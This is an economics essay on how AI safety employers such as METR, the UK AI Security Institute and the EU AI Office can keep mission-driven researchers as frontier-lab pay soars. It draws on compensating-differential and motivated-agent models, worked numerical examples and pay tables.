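# Keeping mission-driven AI safety researchers when commercial pay rises sharply

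## The staff, their employers and the rise in pay

AI safety researchers mainly work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. Some test whether a model could copy itself to other computers without human help. Others attack a model's safeguards to find out what it takes to get past them. Many are mission-driven, meaning that they took lower pay or ruled out some employers because they care about the purpose of the work. Commercial offers for the same skills have risen to several times what governments and universities pay. How many of these researchers stay in safety work as the gap widens, and what their employers could do about it, are mostly questions about labour markets.

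Four kinds of employer compete for AI safety researchers. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable models. Their safety researchers work beside a much larger staff that builds and sells those models. Nonprofits do research and evaluation from outside the labs. METR in Berkeley, one of the better known, measures what models can do on their own and whether they can evade monitoring. Governments also employ safety researchers. The UK AI Security Institute in London tests frontier models, some before release, and the EU AI Office in Brussels enforces the AI Act on companies that make general-purpose models. Universities employ professors and postdoctoral researchers who work on similar questions.

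The employers differ greatly in size. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal study of the AI Act, lists 30 staff at METR and 125 at the EU AI Office, including lawyers and economists. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. Losing three researchers in a month would cut METR's staff by a tenth but could have little effect on a lab of Anthropic's size.

The skills these employers advertise for look much like those of people who build commercial models. In its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, the AI Security Institute asks for experience in training, fine-tuning or evaluating large language models. METR (2026) wants researchers who know how frontier machine-learning projects succeed and fail, and its posting for an infrastructure engineer requires eight years of work with cloud systems but lists familiarity with AI safety only among the "nice to haves". An engineer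 with that background could work for almost any technology company. So when commercial pay rises, safety staff's outside offer (the best job they could take elsewhere) improves too, even if nobody is trying to hire them for safety work.

### Pay at each kind of employer

Pay data for these jobs are patchy. METR and the UK institute print salary ranges in their job advertisements, as does the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute whose pay is a rough guide to British academic research pay. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives ballpark estimates for the labs, based on news stories and Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports. Gardhouse and colleagues used Levels.fyi and a similar site, Glassdoor, for the labs' European offices. Anthropic has had to disclose its finances because it plans to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit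 $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, taken from the company's latest prospectus.

The table gives annual pay in US dollars, with pounds converted at $1.33.

| Employer and role | Annual pay | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, typical researcher | about $1,000,000 | Total pay, including shares | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
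| Anthropic, average of all staff | about $1,280,000 | Cost to the employer, including shares, benefits and payroll tax | Kabir, third quarter of 2026, times four |
| Frontier labs in Europe, senior technical staff | $241,000–$422,000 | Base salary | Gardhouse and colleagues, 2026 |
| METR, member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | Base salary | METR, March 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, junior to principal | $86,000–$193,000 | Salary plus technical allowance | AI Security Institute, September 2026 |
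| EU AI Office, senior technical staff | $52,000–$109,000 | Base salary | Gardhouse and colleagues, from the 2024 pay scale |
| Alan Turing Institute, senior research associate | $73,000–$78,000 | Salary | Alan Turing Institute, July 2026 |
| US postdoctoral researcher | about $50,000 | Total pay | Epoch AI, May 2026 |

The rows are not all directly comparable, because only some include shares and because pay differs between places such as Berkeley and Brussels. The fairest comparison is probably between base salaries for senior technical staff in Europe. Gardhouse and colleagues put that salary at $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK institute. Before shares, a lab therefore pays roughly twice the British government rate and about four times the EU rate. Some lab roles in Europe go above $724,000.

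The difference between London and Brussels comes partly from the "technical allowance" that the UK institute adds to an ordinary civil service salary in each technical offer. At the highest level, the salary is about $99,000 and the allowance is about $94,000. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of the salary, but not of the allowance, into a pension. The EU AI Office has to hire under the European Commission's general employment rules, and Gardhouse and colleagues judge that its salaries are lower than even those at comparable public bodies. They also describe slow recruitment and pressure to balance hires across member states, which a pay rise would not change.

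METR has gone furthest in raising pay toward market rates. An earlier, undated METR advertisement offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000, and Gardhouse and colleagues give $200,000 to $340,000 for its technical roles. The range METR advertised in March 2026 starts more than $100,000 above the older advertisement's minimum, and METR says it may pay "much higher" for exceptional people. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top labs, which seems about right for salaries. But METR is well funded and based in an expensive region, and smaller safety nonprofits may pay much less.

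### Shares, vesting and tender offers

METR cannot match the share-based part of Anthropic's pay. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), relaying a Business Insider report on the same prospectus, splits Anthropic's $1.7 billion of employee costs for the third quarter into $1.1 billion of share-based pay and the rest for salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax. Annualized and divided among 5,300 people, that is roughly $830,000 each in shares and $450,000 each in everything else. The $450,000 falls within METR's advertised range. Nearly the whole gap between a top nonprofit and a frontier lab is therefore equity, which a nonprofit cannot issue.

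These averages include salespeople, lawyers and executives as well as researchers. They measure the expense the company recorded, which can differ a lot from what an employee gained, because American accounting rules generally value a share award on the day it is granted. Someone who joined when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its present value may hold shares worth many times the recorded expense.

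Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own the shares they were promised, usually over several years. Employees who leave early give up any shares that have not yet vested. A tender offer is an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell some of their shares for cash. Without a tender offer or a stock-market listing, employees have no ready way to sell their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, notes that the company's main class of shares had never had a public market.

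Being able to sell shares can draw people to labs or help them leave. Someone at a nonprofit no longer has to discount a lab's offer heavily for risk, and some lab employees become rich enough to take any job they like, including one at METR. Until they sell, they hold a large stake in the company's commercial success, which could conflict with a safety researcher's duty to recommend stopping something. Anthropic appears to worry about this. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that its interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero.

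### The Meta offers and the top of the market

Pay at the labs had been rising for a decade before it became front-page news. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a DeepLearning.AI article from around the start of 2026, traces the rise through press estimates. DeepMind's staffing costs were about $345,000 per employee around the time Google bought it in 2014. Top pay reached $500,000 by 2017 and passed $700,000 for senior engineers around 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's cost per employee in 2026 is almost four times the DeepMind figure, without adjusting for inflation.

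In July 2025 Meta greatly raised the bidding for AI researchers. To staff a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, it offered researchers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. Meta paid much of the money in cash or other liquid form. It also compensated recruits for the unvested shares they would forfeit by leaving, which removed most of the cost that normally makes quitting expensive. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, went to Meta. So did Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models, for a package in the hundreds of millions of dollars that Apple declined to counter.

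The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Tulloch first turned down a Meta package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, and joined the company a few months later. His case shows that even a very large offer may not persuade someone at once, and that a refusal may not be final. A huge package doesn't guarantee a long stay either. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta had recruited for a reported sum of more than $1 billion and who left in September 2026, after one year.

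Epoch AI attributes such high pay to what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Small differences in ability lead to large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker workers cannot replace that person. Both conditions plausibly hold at a frontier lab. A handful of models serve close to a billion users, so even a small improvement has a large total value. Computing power also limits how many experiments a lab can run. Suppose a lab can run ten large experiments at a time, and a star would learn something from three of them while a very good researcher would learn from two. Hiring more very good researchers would help little, because they would all learn from the same two. Epoch AI adds that stars know the results of expensive experiments that rivals have not run, and that the labs believe they are in a race, which makes even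 a slight edge very valuable.

This logic seems less likely to determine what safety researchers are paid. A better test for dangerous behaviour may protect as many people as a better model serves, but customers do not pay for it by the token. The recruits in the DeepLearning.AI article had worked on reasoning models, run model development or founded companies, and the article describes none of them as a safety researcher. The nine-figure packages seem to be the extreme top of a very wide range of pay. For most safety staff, the relevant outside offer is closer to Epoch AI's typical figure of about $1 million a year, and for some it will be lower.

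Demand has also risen well outside the labs. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) analysed about ten million American job advertisements posted between 2018 and 2025. The extra pay for AI skills grew fastest at small and medium-sized firms after generative AI took off in late 2022. Advertisements for AI jobs were also more likely than comparable ones to promise remote work and parental leave. Before 2022, smaller firms tended to offer such benefits partly in place of high pay, but more of them have since offered both. This is a problem for a nonprofit or government office that hopes to make up for a lower salary with flexibility. The study covers AI skills in general, and earlier research it cites put the pay premium for them at roughly 23 percent, which is modest by the standards of frontier labs.

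### Four kinds of departure

People in the field use "retention problem" to mean at least four different events, and pay plays a different part in each.

One such move is from a nonprofit or a government institute to a lab. The pay gap is widest here, and the person has usually accepted a lower salary once already, so the decision depends on whether their reasons for accepting it still hold at current pay levels. The old employer clearly loses, but it is less clear that safety work as a whole does, since the person may continue much the same research with better access to models and computing power. Safety work does lose some independence, because an outside evaluator now works for a company that outsiders need to evaluate. People also move the other way. The UK institute advertises that its technical staff include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, most of whom presumably took a pay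 cut.

The Meta story was about people leaving one lab for a higher bidder. Both employers in such a move pay well by ordinary standards, so a person's attachment to the mission matters mainly if they think one lab handles the dangers of AI better. A safety researcher who changes labs and keeps doing safety work may be no loss to the field.

A researcher can also stop doing safety work without changing employer, by moving to a product team or to capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. Staff turnover figures don't include these moves because the person still works for the company. Their shares continue to vest, and their salary may not change. They may move for a promotion, for more computing power or because they sense that the company's attention is on the other work. This could reduce the amount of safety work more than any of the other three, and it is certainly the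 hardest of the four to see from outside.

Some people leave a lab for reasons that have little to do with pay, such as exhaustion or disagreement over how the company treats risk. A raise would not fix either problem. Unvested shares might delay the departure, but then the company keeps a researcher who no longer believes in what it is doing, which is not obviously a success.

Advertisements, prospectuses and press reports show what employers offer and spend. They rarely show who turned an offer down or how much more pay would have persuaded them, and none of the pay figures above comes from an experiment that varied safety researchers' pay and recorded who stayed. Evidence on how people respond therefore has to come largely from economic models of motivated workers, wage and job-offer data, field experiments in other occupations, the history of public services and universities that lost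 staff to better-paying employers, and case studies of mission-driven organisations. AI employers' contracts and the record of who has left them provide some direct evidence too. Findings from other occupations are hard to apply partly because the pay gaps differ in size. An estimate of how people react when a rival pays 20 percent more is a weak guide to what they will do when it pays five times as much.

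## Compensating wage differentials: why people accept lower pay and when they stop

Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) offers an explanation for why people with the same skills accept different pay. Smith argued that the "whole of the advantages and disadvantages" of jobs in the same area tend toward equality, so a dirty or disreputable job has to pay more than a pleasant or respected one. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage differential. It makes up for differences in how pleasant, risky or meaningful two jobs are. Sherwin Rosen developed the modern theory in works of 1974 and 1986. According to McLaughlin (2020), in *Sherwin Rosen*, he preferred the term "equalizing differences", which is closer to Smith's language.

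*Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015) sets out Rosen's 1986 model, which has only two kinds of job, clean and dirty. All workers are equally productive, but some mind dirt more than others and would need more extra pay to find the dirty job as good as the clean one. Workers who need less than the market pay gap take the dirty job, and the others take the clean one. Employers that can clean up for less than the pay gap do so, because clean jobs let them pay lower wages. The gap settles where the number of people willing to do dirty work equals the number of dirty jobs. The people who mind dirt least then work for the employers with the highest cleaning costs. This is an example of sorting, in which people with different values and abilities end up with different employers.

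For AI safety, the clean job is safety work at a nonprofit or a government institute, and the dirty job is a commercial one. The extra money a person would need is their mission value, the amount of pay they would give up to do the work they believe in. A person stays if

mission pay + mission value ≥ outside pay.

A researcher who earns $300,000 and values the mission at $250,000 would stay if a company offered $500,000 and leave if it offered $600,000. When they leave, they may still believe in the work as much as on the day they joined.

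Mission value also depends on the other job. Someone might need an extra $400,000 to join a trading firm but only $100,000 to join the safety team of a frontier lab, where much of the work would be similar to what they do now.

People seem to trade pay against other things, and to differ in how they do it. Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, cites American employment records in which 40 percent of direct moves between employers are to firms that pay less. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) found that workers agree on which firms pay most but disagree on which they would rather work for. These findings reflect every reason to like a job, including a short commute, so they support the general theory but don't show how much workers value a mission.

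### Marginal and average workers

Suppose that 100 researchers each earn $300,000 in safety work, and that their mission values are spread evenly from $0 to $600,000. If each has an outside offer of $500,000, the pay gap is $200,000. Those with a mission value of at least $200,000 stay, which is about 67 of the 100.

The marginal worker has a mission value of almost exactly $200,000, equal to the pay gap, and is nearly indifferent between staying and leaving. An employer that wants 67 people only has to pay enough to keep the 67th, so the marginal worker determines the gap. The other 66 would have stayed for less, and the average mission value of those who stay is about $400,000, twice the gap.

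Confusing the two figures could lead a director to underestimate departures. A director who learned that staff would give up $400,000 on average might not worry about losing them until outside pay reached $700,000. By then, only 33 of the 67 would remain. Those 33 would have an average mission value of $500,000, so the staff would look more committed than before, even though half had left. Mas describes a similar effect in dangerous jobs. When workplaces become safer, the extra pay for danger can fall because only the most risk-tolerant people still do dangerous work, even though nobody's attitude to danger has changed.

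Differences in mission value at least make the losses gradual. If all 100 researchers had a mission value of $300,000, the average in the example, they would all stay until the outside offer reached $600,000 and leave as soon as it went higher.

An organisation that wants to grow has to recruit people with lower mission values, because those with higher ones already work there. To employ 80 of the 100 against an outside offer of $500,000, it has to attract someone with a mission value of only $120,000, which takes a salary of $380,000. It probably has to pay existing staff the same. *Imperfect Competition, Compensating Differentials and Rent Sharing in the U.S. Labor Market* (Lamadon, Mogstad and Setzler, 2017) models employers that cannot see how much each person likes the job, so a firm that wants more workers of a given type has to raise pay for all of them. With everyone earning $380,000,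 adding 13 people raises the payroll from $20.1 million to $30.4 million, or about $790,000 per new hire.

The average mission value of the staff falls from $400,000 to $360,000. Barigozzi and Burani's *Competition and Screening with Motivated Workers* describes two earlier models in which higher pay also lowers the average motivation of the people willing to take a job. But this applies only when pay rises relative to the outside offer. If both rise by $100,000, the gap is unchanged and the same people are willing to stay.

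Small organisations have an advantage because they need only the people most willing to accept lower pay. The lecture slides *Compensating Differentials* use night work, which some people quite like, to explain that when few jobs have an unusual feature, the marginal worker may have extreme tastes. An employer that needed only ten of the 100 researchers could keep them at $300,000 until outside pay passed $840,000. Early AI safety groups may have been in roughly this position. The field now wants hundreds or thousands of people, and it cannot fill those jobs only with people whose preferences are that strong.

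### Fixed sums and shares of pay

So far, each researcher's mission value has been a fixed sum of money. If the outside offer rises from $500,000 to $900,000, the pay gap becomes $600,000 and nobody stays. To keep the original 67, the employer would have to raise each salary by $400,000, to $700,000, matching the rise in outside pay dollar for dollar.

But someone who would give up $100,000 of a $200,000 salary would probably give up more than $100,000 of a $3 million one. Suppose instead that each person would give up at most a fixed share of outside pay, and that these shares are spread evenly from 0 to 90 percent. A salary of $300,000 is 40 percent below an offer of $500,000, so about 56 of every 100 people would stay. If the offer rises to $900,000, the cut is two-thirds and about 26 stay. At $3 million, the cut is 90 percent and nobody stays.

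| Outside offer | Stay if mission values are fixed sums | Pay that keeps 67 | Stay if mission values are shares of pay | Pay that keeps 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 67 | $300,000 | 56 | $300,000 |
| $900,000 | 0 | $700,000 | 26 | $540,000 |
| $3,000,000 | 0 | $2,800,000 | 0 | $1,800,000 |

In the proportional case, a raise of $240,000 is enough to keep the first 56 when outside pay rises to $900,000, but that is still an 80 percent raise, matching the percentage increase in outside pay. An employer with mission-driven staff can therefore pay less than the market, by either a dollar amount or a percentage, but it still has to raise pay as the market rises to keep the same number of people.

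The exact points at which everyone leaves depend on the upper limits chosen for the example. A person willing to give up 95 percent of outside pay would stay until the offer reached $6 million, and a few people might refuse any sum. Even the 90 percent limit is high. It implies an average of 45 percent, while Lamadon and colleagues estimate that American workers in general would give up 13 percent of their pay to stay in their current jobs.

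The proportional case follows from a common assumption about money, which is that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of pay. Doubling a salary then adds the same satisfaction whether the salary was $50,000 or $5 million. Let *m* be the satisfaction a person gets from the mission, in the same log units. They stay if

ln(mission pay) + *m* ≥ ln(outside pay),

which is the same as

mission pay ≥ outside pay × e^(−*m*).

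The largest pay cut the person would accept is therefore 1 − e^(−*m*) of the outside pay, however high that pay is. Someone with an *m* of 0.69 would give up to half, and someone with an *m* of 2.30 would give up to 90 percent. Lamadon and colleagues use essentially this form, with the logarithm of after-tax pay plus a term for how much each person likes each employer.

### The effect of savings

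A researcher with savings does not live on pay alone. Rosen's model allows for income from outside the job, and savings of *W* can enter the log version in the same way. The person now stays if

*m* ≥ ln[(*W* + outside pay) / (*W* + mission pay)].

Someone choosing between $0.3 million in safety work and $3 million elsewhere needs an *m* of 2.30 to take the safety job if they have no savings, 1.12 if they have $1 million, and only about 0.23 if they have $10 million. A person with an *m* of 0.23 would give up at most about a fifth of their pay if they had no savings, but would give up nine-tenths of it if they had $10 million.

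This calculation exaggerates the effect because it compares one year's pay with a lifetime's savings. If the person expects to stay in either job for four years, the choice is between $1.2 million and $12 million, and the *m* they need with $10 million in savings is 0.68, still far below 2.30.

Wealth makes pay matter less in every decision, including the decision to leave a safety job, so it does not by itself make people loyal to safety organisations. Someone with $10 million saved would quit a $300,000 job and earn nothing for a year for a reason worth only 0.03 log units, and would quit a $3 million job for a reason worth 0.26. A person with no savings could do neither. A nonprofit researcher who has become rich can therefore ignore a lab's offer but can also quit over a bad manager, and a rich lab employee who has lost faith in the company can leave for a nonprofit or for no job at all.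 Employers have to keep very wealthy people mainly through the work itself.

Rosen expected something like this at ordinary incomes. In his 1986 chapter, quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, he wrote that workers with greater earning capacity would "spend" some of it on better working conditions. Mas gives the historical example of night work in the United States, which fell sharply between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. One explanation is that people with higher incomes became less willing to do it. Neither is evidence about people with $10 million, and the logarithm is only a convenient guess for them.

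Anthropic's staff may provide better evidence soon. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that the company opened a tender offer of up to $6 billion for current and former employees in February 2026. In November it went public at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) says that many employees will become millionaires as they sell, but that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. From then on, their vested shares will work like *W* in the formula above.

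### Larger offers for the ablest people

The example gave all 100 researchers the same outside offer, and in Rosen's simple model anyone can take either job. In practice, good jobs can be hard to get. Williams describes a study by Milton Friedman and Simon Kuznets of the incomes of American doctors and dentists, which differed by about 32 percent. Four times as many people applied to medical schools as to dental schools, and Friedman and Kuznets concluded that limits on entry to medicine explained most of the excess in doctors' incomes. Frontier labs are also hard to get into. Fortune reported that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching for Anthropic's hiring process. Some people at safety nonprofits have presumably stayed because no lab has made them an offer, and their mission value can't be inferred from the pay gap.

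The people who get offers are likely to be the most able, and the best of them are offered much more. If, in the earlier proportional case, the ten strongest researchers had offers of $3 million and the other 90 still had offers of $500,000, about 50 people would stay, compared with 56 when everyone had the lower offer. All ten of the strongest would leave, so an organisation that tracked only its retention rate would miss most of the damage.

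Barigozzi and Burani show that this outcome is not inevitable. They model an ordinary firm and a mission-driven firm that compete for workers of differing ability and motivation. When neither firm is strong enough to hire everyone, motivated workers join the mission-driven firm whatever their ability. Under a wide range of assumptions, they earn less there than the ordinary firm would pay them, and more able workers give up more pay. The most able still join because the firm offers different pay for different levels of work, and because motivated workers enjoy contributing to what it produces.

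Both conditions matter for AI safety. METR has room to pay exceptional people more, and the EU AI Office has less. A researcher who is motivated by belonging to a safety organisation gets no more satisfaction from it by being brilliant. One who cares about finding dangerous behaviour in models gets more satisfaction if they are good at finding it, which partly offsets the larger outside offer. Barigozzi and Burani cite an earlier model by Josse Delfgaauw and Robert Dur with the same distinction. In that model, more able workers move to the private sector when motivation is unrelated to output, but not when it depends on output. The satisfaction of good work seems unlikely, however, to grow tenfold when a lab's offer does.

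### Donating the higher pay

A researcher who leaves for a commercial job can still support the mission by donating the extra pay to people who do the work. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours popularised this idea as "earning to give", and its *Earning to give* sets out arguments for and against it.

A researcher who cares only about results can do more good by leaving. If they move from $300,000 to $900,000 and keep their spending the same, they can donate $600,000 a year, ignoring tax. The nonprofit also saves their old salary, so it could hire three people in their place. They should stay only if their own work is worth more than that of the three. Their mission value is then the size of the donation that would do as much good as their staying. That sum does not grow with outside pay, so a high enough offer will always exceed it. A researcher who values doing the work themselves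 will not see a donation of any size as a substitute.

*Serving the Public Interest in Several Ways* (Dur and van Lent, 2017) models people who feel a "warm glow" from their own contribution and get the same glow from useful work as from donations of equal effect. In the model, more altruistic people are more likely to choose public service, but only up to a point. Beyond that, people in either job donate enough to reach the total contribution they want, so additional altruism no longer affects which job they choose. If safety researchers were like this, the most altruistic would be no harder to hire away than the moderately altruistic.

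The evidence for this model is mixed. In German survey data, Dur and van Lent found that workers in ordinary jobs donated more than equally altruistic workers in public service. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers controlled for income, so it may reflect higher earnings rather than a wish to make up for less useful work. Dutch data on volunteering gave the model some support, mainly among older workers.

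Donating makes the most practical sense where a field is short of money. Donations are also easier than a researcher's skills to redirect to whichever problem looks most urgent. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Jeff Kaufman, who was a software engineer at Google. In an illustrative table, Kaufman earns $250,000 and donates half, at a time when a nonprofit chief executive might earn $65,000. Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away about $2 million over 13 years. But in 2022 Kaufman left Google to work on early detection of pandemics, and the couple now expect to do most of their good through their work.

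One argument against taking a better-paid job in order to donate is that people's intentions fade, especially among colleagues who spend freely. A public pledge may help, and 80,000 Hours reports that many people have kept to their plans. A more serious objection for AI safety is that the job itself may do harm. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a harmful job in order to donate, and points to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud charges. A safety researcher who believes that more capable models increase the danger could hardly justify building them by funding research on how to contain them. Joining a lab's safety team would be less of a problem.

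Donations may also be worth less than they used to be. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, or $112 billion at the listing price, and Pollard reports that the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. If even a small part of this reaches AI safety, nonprofits could have plenty of money but too few people able to use it well. A researcher's donation would then be a poor substitute for the researcher's work. None of this money is certain, and Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw their pledge and that its value depends on the share price. The same article also describes a company match of up to three to one, which would make donations from Anthropic employees more valuable, since a charity could receive four dollars for each dollar an employee gives.

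Whether someone should donate or do the work therefore depends on how much each organisation needs money and how hard that person is to replace. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the organisations which they would prefer. The forum post *Earn To Give $1M/year or Work Directly?* collects answers to that question for people who earn about $1 million a year. Its author thinks donating is rarely so clearly better that they should rule out applying for direct work.

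## The motivated-agent model and the effect of a rising outside offer

An employer needs its staff to stay and to work well, but it often cannot see how hard they are trying. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, analyse retention and effort together. In their model, motivated agents are workers who gain personally when a project whose purpose they share succeeds. They work harder for the same pay, so an employer whose mission they share can pay them less. The model can be used to calculate how that saving changes as commercial pay rises.

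### Pay, effort and motivation

In the model, an employer hires one worker to carry out one project, which either succeeds or fails. Success is worth π to the employer. For a company, π is money, while for a nonprofit it can include the value its leaders place on the mission. Success is also worth θ to the worker, on top of any pay. Failure is worth nothing to either of them.

The worker chooses a level of effort, *e*, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by *e*²/2, so each extra unit lowers it by more than the last. The employer cannot observe effort and so cannot pay for it directly. It pays a fixed wage, *w*, whatever happens, and a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. The worker has no savings to pay a penalty for failure, so the fixed wage cannot go below a subsistence level. The employer never sets it higher, because a larger fixed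 wage, unlike a larger bonus, does not encourage effort.

The worker expects to gain *e*(*b* + θ) + *w* − *e*²/2. A little more effort brings in *b* + θ and costs *e*, so the worker's best choice is

*e* = *b* + θ.

Motivation is therefore a perfect substitute for a bonus. Someone with a θ of 0.3 and no bonus works exactly as hard as an unmotivated person with a bonus of 0.3.

The best bonus for the employer depends on *u*, the value of the worker's outside offer after subtracting the cost of effort in that job. If *u* is low, the worker will stay anyway, and the only reason to pay a bonus is to get more effort. The employer expects to gain (π − *b*)(*b* + θ) − *w*. A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of its value, and the best balance is

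*b* = max(0, (π − θ)/2).

A worker who cares about success more than the employer does gets no bonus at all. If *u* is high, the bonus also has to persuade the worker to stay. At the worker's chosen effort the job is worth (*b* + θ)²/2 + *w* to them, and setting that equal to *u* gives

*b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − θ.

The outside market now determines the bonus, and the employer gets a discount of θ. Few nonprofits pay bonuses for successful projects, but *b* can stand for any reward that depends on results, such as a promotion.

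### A worked example

Suppose the subsistence wage is 0, a nonprofit values success at 0.6, and the worker's θ is 0.3. The worker could instead join a company, where success is worth π₀ to the employer and has no personal value to the worker. Companies compete for scarce workers until they make no profit, so the company pays all of π₀ as a bonus for success. The worker's effort there is π₀, and the offer is worth π₀²/2.

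While commercial pay is low, the nonprofit pays a bonus of (0.6 − 0.3)/2, or 0.15, and the worker's effort is 0.45. The company's offer becomes better only when its bonus, π₀, passes 0.45. The nonprofit then has to pay π₀ − 0.3, so its bonus rises one for one with the company's. When π₀ reaches 0.9, the nonprofit's bonus is 0.6, the full value it places on success, and it cannot break even if π₀ rises further.

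Expected pay in the table is the bonus multiplied by the probability of success.

| Commercial payoff and bonus | Nonprofit bonus | Expected commercial pay | Expected nonprofit pay | Nonprofit discount | Nonprofit's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 25% | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 67% | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 50% | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 40% | 0.11 |
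| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 33% | 0 |

As the payoff goes from 0.30 to 0.45, expected commercial pay more than doubles. The nonprofit keeps all its staff without raising pay, because the bonus it was already paying to encourage effort made the job better than it needed to be. Between 0.45 and 0.90, commercial pay rises fourfold, and the nonprofit has to raise its own pay eightfold to keep its staff. A director who had seen only the first increase could easily conclude, wrongly, that staff do not respond to outside pay. The discount shrinks as a share of pay because the worker's motivation, θ, does not grow with the market, like the fixed-sum mission values in the earlier stay-or-leave calculations.

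The bigger bonuses also raise effort at the nonprofit, from 0.45 to 0.90. So in the model, a commercial boom makes mission work more productive until the employer can no longer afford the bonuses. An organisation with a fixed budget would gain little from this, because it has little room to raise bonuses.

The example assumes that the worker places no value on commercial success, which does not fit a frontier lab's safety team. If the worker would value success at the lab at 0.2, the lab's offer is as attractive as an ordinary company's offer with a payoff 0.2 higher. The nonprofit would then need a bonus of 0.5 instead of 0.3 when the lab's payoff is 0.6. It would stop breaking even at a lab payoff of 0.7 instead of 0.9.

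### Success that nobody can measure

An employer can pay a bonus for success only if both sides can tell whether the project succeeded. In safety research they often cannot. If a test finds no dangerous behaviour, the model may be safe or the test may be poor, and no one can observe the accidents that a safeguard prevents. The employer could reward something it can count, such as papers, but researchers might then write more papers without improving safety.

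Suppose the nonprofit in the example can pay only a fixed wage. The worker's effort is then 0.3, which comes from motivation alone. At a commercial payoff of 0.6, the nonprofit needs a wage of 0.135 to keep the worker, and its expected gain is 0.045, a quarter of its gain with a bonus. Above a commercial payoff of about 0.67, the nonprofit no longer breaks even. An employer that cannot measure success is therefore more exposed to rising outside pay, and it depends more on hiring people who care, because nothing else will make them work hard.

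### Matching people to missions

Motivated safety researchers do not all have the same mission. One may want to publish independent tests of frontier models, and another to build safeguards into them. Besley and Ghatak model two missions and assume that workers gain more from success when they share their employer's mission.

Suppose that θ is 0.3 for a worker who shares the mission and 0.1 for one who does not, and that outside offers are weak. The well-matched worker gets a bonus of 0.15 and exerts effort of 0.45, while the other gets 0.25 and exerts 0.35. Among mission-driven employers, the ones that pay the largest bonuses therefore get the least effort, even though each bonus raises the effort of the worker who gets it. Someone comparing organisations without knowing how well their staff were matched could mistake this pattern for crowding out, in which money reduces people's own motivation.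 The model treats θ as fixed, so it does not include crowding out.

Besley and Ghatak prove that an arrangement can last only if every worker is with an employer who shares their mission. If two employers each had a worker better suited to the other, an employer and a worker with the same mission could pair up and have more to divide between them. Competition between mission-driven employers can therefore raise effort and reduce the need for bonuses. They use this result to argue for letting schools adopt different curricula and recruit teachers who believe in them.

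By the same reasoning, several safety organisations with distinct approaches might keep more people at a given salary than one large organisation with a blended approach. But the proof assumes that each mission has as many jobs as workers and that everyone can find the right employer without spending time or money. A researcher who cares about a neglected problem may find no employer working on it.

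### The mission as a substitute for pay

An employer can also adjust its mission to suit its staff. Suppose a nonprofit can choose any mission on a scale from 0, fully public research, to 1, confidential testing for companies. Its director's ideal is 0.8 and the researcher's is 0.2. Success at their own ideal mission is worth 0.6 to the director and 0.3 to the researcher. For each of them, that value falls by half the square of the distance between their ideal and the mission the nonprofit adopts, which is the form Besley and Ghatak use.

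If the director insists on 0.8, the researcher's θ falls to 0.12. With a weak outside offer, the bonus is 0.24, effort is 0.36 and the employer's expected gain is 0.13. A compromise at the midpoint, 0.5, cuts the bonus to 0.15 and raises effort to 0.41. The employer's expected gain rises to 0.16, even though the director likes the mission less. Besley and Ghatak show that the midpoint is the best choice for the employer in this case.

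Compromise is worth still more to the employer when outside pay is high. If the commercial payoff is 0.6, an employer that insists on 0.8 would have to pay a bonus of 0.48 and would be left with 0.07. At the midpoint, it would pay a bonus of 0.35 and be left with 0.13. So compromising raises the employer's gain by about a quarter when the outside offer is weak and by three-quarters when it is strong.

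But staff will accept lower pay for a mission only if they expect it to last. An employer that can choose the mission after hiring will choose its own favourite, and applicants who foresee this will want more money. Besley and Ghatak suggest several protections, including nonprofit status, trustees who safeguard the mission, and promotion from within. Donors can undo these protections by offering money on condition that the organisation changes direction, and the gift then reduces the staff's motivation. For this reason, Besley and Ghatak conjecture that nonprofits with endowments are generally more productive.

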